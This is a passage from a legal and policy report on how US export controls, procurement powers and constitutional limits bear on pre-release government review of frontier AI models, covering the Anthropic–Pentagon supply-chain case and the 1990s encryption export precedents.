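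The rule makes permission to ship chips depend on who will use them remotely. Because the chips are physical goods, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to claim that renting computing power is an export. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the subject as "chips and servers". Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

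The June order, which treated access to a model as an export, looks more unusual because BIS chose a more conventional legal basis five months later for a rule on the same general problem. An agency does not give up a power by choosing not to use it, but a developer could cite the difference in court.

BIS could use the same method for review by licensing chips only to foreign data centres that agreed to run reviewed models. This might even reach foreign and open-weight models. But it would not affect an American developer that served foreign users from data centres in Virginia, because no chips would leave the country.

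### The rise and removal of category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also put powerful models on its control list, so that the same rule applied to every developer. It did this in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created category 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish their weights. An analysis on JD Supra gives the threshold as 10²⁶ training operations, the figure the FRONTIER Act later used, and describes a worldwide licence requirement.

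The category also covered some weights produced abroad with controlled American chips, including weights that a foreign company had modified by further training, so a developer could not avoid the rule simply by training its model in another country.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The regulations still contained a provision on 4E091 in August 2026, although many accounts describe the rule as rescinded from May 2025. BIS formally removed the category in November, in the same rule that restricted chips in data centres. So the regulations still included a control on weights when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it.

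A new entry could publicly identify the models it covers, which the June letter did not do. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could start with 0Y521, a temporary category it uses while deciding how to classify a new item permanently. Publishing technical criteria there would at least let other developers see what worried the government. But a list entry only identifies a controlled item and does not change the definition of an export. A new entry for weights would therefore cover hosting them abroad and giving foreign staff access to them, but would not change how the law treats ordinary online use.

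### Emergency economic powers

The president could try using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead. After declaring an emergency over a serious foreign threat, the president can block many kinds of transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That language suits an online service better than the word "export" does. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services.

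A general review condition would still be hard to fit into the emergency act. It would restrict sales to Canadians and Germans because of a danger in an American product, so the government would struggle to explain what foreign threat it was addressing. President Trump's existing 2019 emergency order on information technology does not help much, because he designed it to keep risky foreign products out of the United States. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling also showed that a majority of the justices will not read the act as a grant of every useful economic power. Sanctions on named Chinese military users would be much easier to defend.

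The act also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Harvard Law Review describes this as a limit that the export regulations lack. But section 4817, one of the two provisions in Lutnick's letter, bars Commerce from using it to control technology covered by that same part of the emergency act. The protection excludes some material under national security export controls, and nobody knows whether it covers AI. The Treasury has traditionally limited it to material that already exists, a condition that a model's weights meet, as a book does, but that a chatbot's answer, generated on request, does not.

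### How BIS could write a review condition

The simplest method is to require an individual licence and make a completed review one of its terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security already does something similar for chips. Under a January 2026 policy, an independent laboratory must test every shipment of certain advanced chips before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips have the capabilities described in the licence application.

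A chip test gives a fairly definite result, but reviewers of a model must judge what a determined attacker could do with it. Timing would also be harder, because a developer might wait up to 30 days for the review and then up to 90 days for the licence, and would need another licence for the next model. BIS could shorten the wait by processing the application during the review.

A licence exception for reviewed models would avoid most individual applications, and section 4817 expressly allows exceptions to its controls. BIS removed several of the 2025 rule's exceptions along with 4E091. A new one might read roughly as follows:

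- The developer gives an approved reviewer the version it plans to export, at least 30 days in advance.
- The reviewer reports its findings to BIS and the developer.
- If the reviewer misses the deadline, the developer may go ahead.
- A serious finding suspends the exception for that model only, and BIS must explain the reason in writing.
- The developer submits later versions that are substantially more capable.

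The third term would stop a shortage of reviewers from turning into an export ban. The fourth would give developers some of the certainty they lacked in June. The government could safely apply both to exports of weights under current law, but applying them to all foreign users would be much safer if Congress first passed the Remote Access Security Act.

ECRA limits how BIS could pay for such a scheme, because the government may not charge a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). If review were part of the application, Congress would probably have to fund the government's testers. BIS could let developers hire private laboratories, because the money would not go to the government, but developers would then choose and pay their own examiners. Anthropic promised in June to supply computing power for government tests. Requiring a developer to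 do so as a condition of its licence might also look like a fee.

The government could instead use the American AI Exports Program to reward review. President Trump created the program by executive order in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. Groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department, and the packages it selects can get diplomatic support and help with federal loans and guarantees. Under the order, applicants already describe how they will keep their models secure, so Commerce could prefer packages whose models have completed review.

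This preference would be the easiest of the three to defend, because a developer that declined review could still sell abroad without the government's help. It would also have the least effect, because a company with hundreds of millions of users may not need a federal loan guarantee to find foreign customers.

### What a court could review

Export rules are unusually hard to challenge. Agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, and a court can strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly explained. ECRA exempts Commerce's export rules from both the comment process and this type of court review. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated in a November rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), that it need not give notice, take comments or delay the effective date. BIS could therefore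 put a review condition into effect immediately.

The exemption does not obviously remove the comment period in section 4817, because that duty comes from ECRA itself. BIS could avoid the argument by using ECRA's general licensing powers. The U.S. Code also says that Commerce may use ECRA only to further all of the act's listed objectives, but judges would probably be reluctant to weigh those objectives themselves.

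A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, or argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its legal powers. The second claim rarely succeeds. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that the challenger must show that the agency went beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The D.C. Circuit had used a similar test in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), when it refused relief to a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on an export blacklist.

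Under this standard, a developer could have excellent evidence that its model was no more dangerous than its competitors' and still lose, because Commerce does not exceed its powers merely by being wrong about the danger. The argument that remote use is not an export is more promising, since the two provisions in Lutnick's letter cover only exports and similar transfers. But a judge might find the definition too unclear for Commerce's reading to be a plain violation. If a model qualifies as informational material, the ban on controlling such material is closer to the specific prohibition that courts look for.

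Legion LegalTech, which had built its platform on Fable 5, made several of these arguments in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. It had employees in Canada, where the order's worldwide licence requirement applied. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the emergency powers act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction.

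Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before the court had decided whether it was lawful. No report of a ruling or a dismissal had appeared by early December. The government can argue that the case is moot because there is no longer a live dispute to resolve. Legion could reply that Commerce might do the same thing again, and that courts do not always let a defendant end a case by stopping the conduct. The wording of the withdrawal helps Legion a little because, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based it on the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models and did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to restrict them.

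## Constitutional limits and the Anthropic supply-chain case

Even where a statute lets officials withhold a contract or a licence, the Constitution limits what they can demand in return and how they can treat a developer that refuses. Two courts considered those limits in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) over how the military could use Claude. The dispute did not involve pre-release review, but it is the best available example of a condition turning into a punishment, because it began with an ordinary contract term and ended with the government labelling an American AI company a security risk.

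### Two powers to exclude a supplier

The Pentagon used two statutes against Anthropic. Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that attackers could reach military computer systems through the companies that supply them. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to every federal agency. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains the first statute, and Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) describes how a company can challenge a determination in court under the second.

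| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| The risk | "An adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology, or extract data |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, after a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs |
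| Notice | To committees of Congress, but not to the supplier in advance | To Congress and to the supplier, which has 30 days to respond; in an urgent case the agency can act first |
| Scope | Contracts and subcontracts for national security systems | The agency's own contracts and subcontracts for the technology concerned |
| Court review | A district court, though the statute blocks some challenges if the department limits disclosure | The D.C. Circuit, if the supplier files within 60 days |

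Neither statute lets an agency interfere with a supplier's private business.

### From a contract term to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave military customers looser terms than the public, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem while they were in force. During that period, it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret facility clearance.

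In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract term that would allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

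Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

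The Pentagon first set a term for a service it wanted to buy. Anthropic could decline, and the Pentagon could go to a competitor. Excluding the company from national security contracts was much harsher, but it still concerned the military's own systems. The ban on commercial activity went beyond those systems. Read literally, it would have stopped a company making boots for the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. The government later conceded that no statute authorised that ban. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

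### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go to the D.C. Circuit, while most other claims start in a trial court. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act, then upheld it two to one on 25 September.

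The government's case changed in court. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Government lawyers dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that it might secretly "poison" a later version. They said trust had broken down because Anthropic had insisted on its restrictions, one of its executives had questioned a particular use of Claude, and the company had criticised the Pentagon in public. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more persuasively that a commander who depends on an AI system cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of it.

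That is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could. "The Department of War could just stop using Claude," she wrote in March, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She found no evidence for the poisoning theory. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version of Claude before it enters service, a deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon decides when to replace it. She read section 3252 as covering secret acts such as sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

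Lin also ruled that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The government's files did not describe the less intrusive measures he was supposed to have considered. Under Pentagon rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who held a different post. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to give his order.

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon far more latitude. In its April order, the court called the questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But it thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted by MeriTalk. At the May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the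 government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. He held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes his conclusion that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

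AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* partly attributes the courts' earlier disagreement to the two statutes. The wording supports this, because "any person" can include an American supplier that is not an adversary. Together, the two final rulings leave Anthropic free to compete for civilian contracts but keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. Any appeal from Lin's decision would go to the Ninth Circuit. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government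 rulings in three major cases since 2018. No report of a decision had appeared by early December.

For pre-release review, the D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more, because any agency can use the 2018 act. If unpredictability and distrust are enough, an agency head could try to exclude a developer that declined review, arguing that an untested model from an uncooperative supplier might misbehave. No agency is known to have tried this. The trade group CCIA complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

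Under Lin's approach, an open refusal would not be enough. Her approach also gives developers a reason to accept testing, because Claude's test history was among the best evidence against the government's suspicions.

### Whether models and their answers are speech

The First Amendment restricts a review requirement only if the requirement burdens speech. The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The opinion is not binding because the court withdrew it so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

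In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code but said judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it. The government can regulate that function if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not burden much more speech than it needs to.

No court has ruled on whether the First Amendment protects model weights. A person cannot read billions of numbers as a programmer reads source code, and the *Bernstein* panel left open whether the amendment protects even object code. But researchers study, modify and discuss published weights, so a court might well treat posting them as a way of sharing research. A developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model would find this argument harder to make.

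A developer challenging pre-release review under the First Amendment could argue that its model's answers are protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards. A developer could say that it shapes a model's answers in much the same way, through training. But the Court did not decide whether its reasoning covers feeds that respond only to what users do, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a choice that a company leaves to AI expresses anyone's view. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights.

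What the test measures also matters. The government could rely on *Junger* to defend a test of whether a model can break into a network, because that test concerns what the model does. A judge might apply a stricter standard to a test of whether the model explains how to grow a pathogen, since that concerns the information in its answers. Outside its own purchases, the government would have the most difficulty defending a test for political slant.

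### Approval before publication

A prior restraint is an official order or rule that forbids speech before it happens. American courts very rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. If releasing a model is speech, a rule that forbids release until a reviewer approves is a prior restraint. A fixed 30-day wait that ends regardless of what the reviewer finds is easier to defend because no official can refuse permission, though it still delays publication. A duty to give the government a copy on release day would not restrain publication.

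The Supreme Court set out how a system of advance approval must work in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), after a Baltimore cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. It required three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court to stop the film, and must prove that the law does not protect it.
- Any ban before the court rules must be short and have a fixed limit.
- The court must decide promptly.

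The Court has since relaxed these requirements for permits that do not depend on what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a city issuing park event permits needs clear standards but not the full set of safeguards. Whether a cyber test is more like a park permit, as the government would argue, or film censorship, as a developer would, probably depends on what the reviewer tests for.

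The government's 2026 process would do badly under *Freedman* if it were made compulsory without other changes. Developers cannot check its classified threshold themselves. The June order on Fable 5 had no end date and left Anthropic to apply for permission. Courts can rarely review export decisions. The *Bernstein* panel had similar objections to encryption licensing, which gave officials wide discretion and had no firm final deadline or real judicial check. The 72-hour emergency order proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which only a court could extend, comes much closer to what the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*.

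The government has one precedent for obtaining by contract the right to review a publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing to the agency before publishing it. But the officer had held a position of trust with access to secrets. A developer that received classified threat information from reviewers might reasonably accept a similar limit on using that information, but extending the limit to every model the company makes would be hard to justify.

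### Terms of the service and control of the supplier

The government imposes an unconstitutional condition when it offers a benefit only to people who give up a constitutional right. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred doctors in federally funded family-planning projects from advising patients about abortion as part of those projects. The Court reasoned that the government may decide what it pays for, and that clinics could still give the advice in separate work that they funded themselves.

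Federal law required groups that received money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down this condition for the American groups that sued. Because a group cannot profess a belief in its funded projects and disown it elsewhere, the condition also controlled what the groups said with their own money.

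A test of the model an agency is buying is like the condition in *Rust*, because the developer can satisfy the agency and still release whatever it likes to everyone else. A term that forbids a contractor to release any model before review looks more like the AIDS condition, because the developer cannot obey it for federal customers and ignore it for the public. The same distinction applies to Anthropic's dispute. The "all lawful uses" term covered the service the Pentagon was buying, while the ban on commercial activity covered business that did not involve the government.

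The government has two good replies. First, a safety test does not make a developer profess anything, and compelled belief most troubled the Court in the AIDS case. Second, the Court said in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006) that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same duty directly. If a law requiring every developer to complete a short review would survive a First Amendment challenge, a contract term requiring the same review should too. The design of the review therefore matters more than the legal means used to impose it. A condition with clear criteria, a firm deadline and quick access to a judge would be much safer legally than one without them.

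The government cannot rely on *Rust* to defend an export condition, because it is not paying for anything. The Supreme Court held in a 2020 sequel to the AIDS case that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own. But American developers do, and so do foreigners living in the United States. A rule that cut off the French student in Ohio would therefore be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one limited to customers in France.

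### Pressure and retaliation

Officials act unlawfully when they use an otherwise lawful power to punish criticism. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a county in Kansas until its commissioners, whom he had criticised, ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech, although judges must weigh that speech against the government's interests as a customer. The National Rifle Association later accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it as a client. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously held that officials cannot coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech on the government's behalf.

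A company claiming retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Lin thought the evidence against the Pentagon was plain. Michael wrote in his memo that Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Lin did not think the *Umbehr* balance applied, because a ban on dealing with other companies goes beyond anything a customer can do, but she would have reached the same result if it did.

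The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's First Amendment claim, as Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reported. The court's opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), begins by explaining that the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) likewise attributes the designation to the contract terms rather than the company's speech. The two courts therefore disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Both readings were possible because Anthropic had made its refusal and its criticism together.

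The same confusion could easily arise over review if a developer publicly called a reviewer incompetent, declined to submit its next model and then lost its federal contracts. Officials could defend themselves much better if they had already published the penalty for declining review and applied it to other companies. They should also keep contract negotiators away from the safety findings, which the Pentagon did not do when it had Michael write the memo.

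Law360 suggests that the D.C. Circuit's ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If AI developers react the same way, the public will hear less about reviews that go wrong.

### Notice, reasons and secret evidence

No company has a right to a federal contract, so failing a test for one purchase would not usually raise a constitutional claim. The government can raise one if it damages a company's reputation and also takes away its right to compete for contracts. In August 2026, in a case the Northern District of California relied on, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had done this to Hesai by labelling it a "Chinese military company". The court said the Pentagon should have warned Hesai, disclosed its unclassified reasons and let the company reply before applying the label, unless there was a specific need for urgency. It sent the decision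 back to the Pentagon without cancelling the label.

Anthropic's case shows why a chance to reply can matter. Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of how the Pentagon runs Claude, and the company could have corrected it in a short letter. But Anthropic learned the detailed reasons for its exclusion only after it sued. The Pentagon offered reconsideration after the exclusion took effect, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had received a decision on 4 June, three months later. The court nevertheless accepted that the Pentagon could use the 2018 act's urgent procedure. Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

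Courts do not always require the government to reveal classified evidence, even though withholding it makes a reply harder. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company forced to sell wind farms near a Navy site should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it, but that the government could withhold the classified evidence.

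A reviewer using the NSA's secret cyber benchmark could follow the same approach. It could tell the developer which version it tested, which capability exceeded the threshold and how serious the problem was, without revealing the test questions. The developer's staff with security clearances could check the method and ask for a second run. If the reviewer said only that the model had failed, the developer would have no specific finding to answer and a judge might have little to review.

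### Five review conditions against these limits

| Condition | Speech | Control of other conduct | Process and pressure | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agency tests the model it is buying | Little burden, because the developer can still release its models freely | None beyond the purchase | Normal contract procedures are probably enough | How far a buyer may test for political views |
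| A contractor must complete review of every model before release | A fixed delay, with no power to refuse | Covers products the government does not buy | Low risk if the rules are public and the reviewer has a deadline | Whether weights or answers are speech, and whether a short wait is a prior restraint |
| A contractor must pass review of every model before release | Officials can block publication, so the *Freedman* safeguards may apply | The broadest control of the five through purchasing | The developer needs reasons and a chance to reply before it loses its contracts | Whether a test of dangerous capability depends on content |
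| A developer must complete review before foreigners get access | Most serious for open-weight models, which nobody can publish only to Americans | Restricts private sales directly | Secret evidence and limited court review make mistakes hard to correct | Whether export licensing of models needs the *Freedman* safeguards |
| An agency excludes a developer as a supply-chain risk for refusing review | Depends on whether officials are punishing criticism | Lawful only for the agency's own contracts and subcontracts | Written findings, plus notice and 30 days to reply under the 2018 act unless the case is urgent | Whether refusing review counts as a risk, which the full D.C. Circuit could affect if it rehears Anthropic's case |

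## Earlier cases in which a government review opened a market

The US government has used its purchasing and export powers to influence technology companies before. In the 1990s it used both on encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It still reviews some encryption products before export. Federal agencies must also protect sensitive data with laboratory-tested encryption, and they rely on a shared security assessment when they buy cloud services. None of these programmes dealt with anything like a frontier AI model, but they show what companies will do for access to a market and how long a slow review can delay that access.

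### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an encryption system that the government could decrypt. The chip that ran it became known as Clipper. Blaze (2011) recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government persuaded AT&T to put Clipper in its device and in return agreed to buy many of the devices at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the original version of the device.

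Clipper relied on key escrow, in which someone other than the user holds a copy of the key:

1. The government kept a key to every chip, split between NIST and the Treasury.
2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key to that call, encrypted so that only someone with the chip's own key could read it.
3. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call until it had received a valid block.
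4. Police who tapped the line could ask both agencies for their halves of the chip's key, recover the key to the call and listen.

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip in April 1993 and made its encryption system a federal standard, FIPS 185, in 1994. The standard covered sensitive but unclassified government calls. Use outside the government was voluntary, but officials hoped industry would adopt it.

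Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a way around the escrow that year. The receiving chip did not have the other chip's key, so it could only test the block of data against a 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then make a strongly encrypted call that police could not unlock. Most of the system's details were classified, but the NSA had given Blaze the hardware for his experiments and let him publish the results.

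AT&T was the only company that made a full Clipper product. Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without the flaw, because software could already encrypt communications at almost no cost and a database of everyone's keys would have been an obvious target for thieves. The government's purchase changed what AT&T sold to everybody, a larger effect than most review conditions would be designed to have, but it could not create demand among other customers. NIST retired the standard as obsolete in 2015, according to *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip*.

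### Easier exports in return for key recovery

Americans could use any encryption within the country, but for years exporters generally could not sell products with keys longer than 40 bits. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration used export controls partly to influence the domestic market, since most companies did not want to make separate versions for American and foreign customers.

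Every extra bit doubles the time needed to try all the possible keys. In January 1997 it took 3.5 hours to break a 40-bit key. At the same speed, a 56-bit key could have taken about 26 years. Permission to export 56-bit products was therefore valuable, and at the end of 1996 the government offered it in exchange for a promise. The terms are in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule issued by the office that later became BIS:

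- The company submitted its product for a one-time review, along with a plan to build or market products with key recovery. This was a new name for escrow, and a private company could now hold the spare key.
- It could then export 56-bit products without key recovery until the end of 1998.
- Every six months it had to renew this permission by meeting the milestones in its plan.
- Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length.

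This encryption policy is the closest precedent for an export condition on AI, because the government gave companies access to foreign markets in return for future cooperation and kept checking that it continued. President Clinton also determined that encryption exports could do harm even if foreign companies sold comparable products, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing secrets. An administration that treated AI models the same way would not have to answer Anthropic's main argument in June 2026, that competing models could do what Fable 5 did.

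The offer led several companies to develop key recovery products, and a group of these companies formed an alliance in 1996 to work out how to sell them. Businesses had their own reason to want a spare key to stored files, since an employee might lose the original. They had much less reason to want one for phone calls and messages, and they objected to the government deciding who could hold it. In March 1998 more than 100 companies and organisations, including some members of the alliance, launched a campaign against both mandatory key recovery and the export limits.

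Foreign competitors were not subject to the U.S. export controls on encryption. A 1997 survey found 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, and by June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted more than 800 from 35. Supporters of the controls replied that few people used the foreign products and that some were weaker than advertised. American companies also found ways around the rules. Printed source code was exempt, so Network Associates arranged for a Swiss firm to rebuild its 128-bit program, PGP, from a published book. A Dutch firm then sold the Swiss version abroad.

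The technical case for the policy also weakened. A group of cryptographers warned that key recovery would create "a new and vulnerable path" for thieves. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed, for less than $250,000, that 56-bit keys were vulnerable too, so the government's offer lost much of its value within two years.

### The retreat of 2000

The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In September 1998 it dropped the key recovery requirement for 56-bit products. A year later it announced that companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers in nearly every country after a technical review, and it issued the rules in January 2000. Congress never passed a law to relax the controls, although 257 members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to do so. Privacy groups still wanted a law, because a later administration could reverse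 the rules.

Blaze offers some evidence that the retreat did little damage to law enforcement. Police encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps reported for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence they wanted. These figures exclude foreign intelligence, which was the NSA's main concern.

Blaze writes that the export limits, while they lasted, discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards, at a time when engineers were laying the foundations of the web. The limits were better at holding back strong encryption, which customers wanted, than at getting companies to add key recovery, which customers distrusted. A rule that only required developers to submit AI models for testing would not make them add or remove features, so the failure of key recovery is weak evidence against such a rule. The encryption case is more comparable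 to a rule that required models to pass the tests, if passing meant removing abilities that foreign customers could get from another supplier.

### The encryption review that remains

A lighter form of the technical review of 2000 continues under License Exception ENC, which covers encryption. For the more sensitive products, a company sends the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a classification request with answers to a technical questionnaire. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews the request. BIS's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* allows the company to export if BIS has not objected within 30 days, though BIS can pause that period if it needs more information.

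The default permission matters because official answers can be slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 201 days to close classification requests in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. It closed 3,700 requests that year, 1,100 of them for encryption, but the report gives no separate average for encryption. Ordinary export licences, for which applicants have to wait, took an average of 62 days in 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

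The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also reduced the number of products it reviews. In a 2010 rule, it ended the 30-day wait for most less sensitive products and had companies classify these themselves and report once a year. According to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021), BIS exempted mass-market chips and some software in 2021 but kept the review for cryptographic libraries and for "non-standard" methods that no recognised body has published or approved.

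Software for breaking into or disrupting networks still needs a request. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance page *License Exception ENC*, a company can ship such tools to a list of favoured countries as soon as it files the request. After 30 days it can sell to private customers in most other countries, but it needs a licence to sell to foreign governments outside the list. BIS therefore already controls exports of hacking tools that use encryption by limiting who can buy them, rather than banning them worldwide as it did with Fable 5.

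Published source code faces the lightest controls. The 1996 rule kept controls on encryption software even when anyone could download it, and the *Bernstein* and *Junger* lawsuits challenged such controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let programmers post free source code without review from January 2000 if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* explains that since 2021 the email has been required only for non-standard encryption.

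The current process does not require companies to make their encryption stronger or weaker. In 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration described its review as a way to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". American companies fill in questionnaires and sales reports, from which officials learn what the companies are selling and, for some products, where it goes. The review has probably lasted because it requires so little of companies.

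### FIPS 140 and the queue for validation

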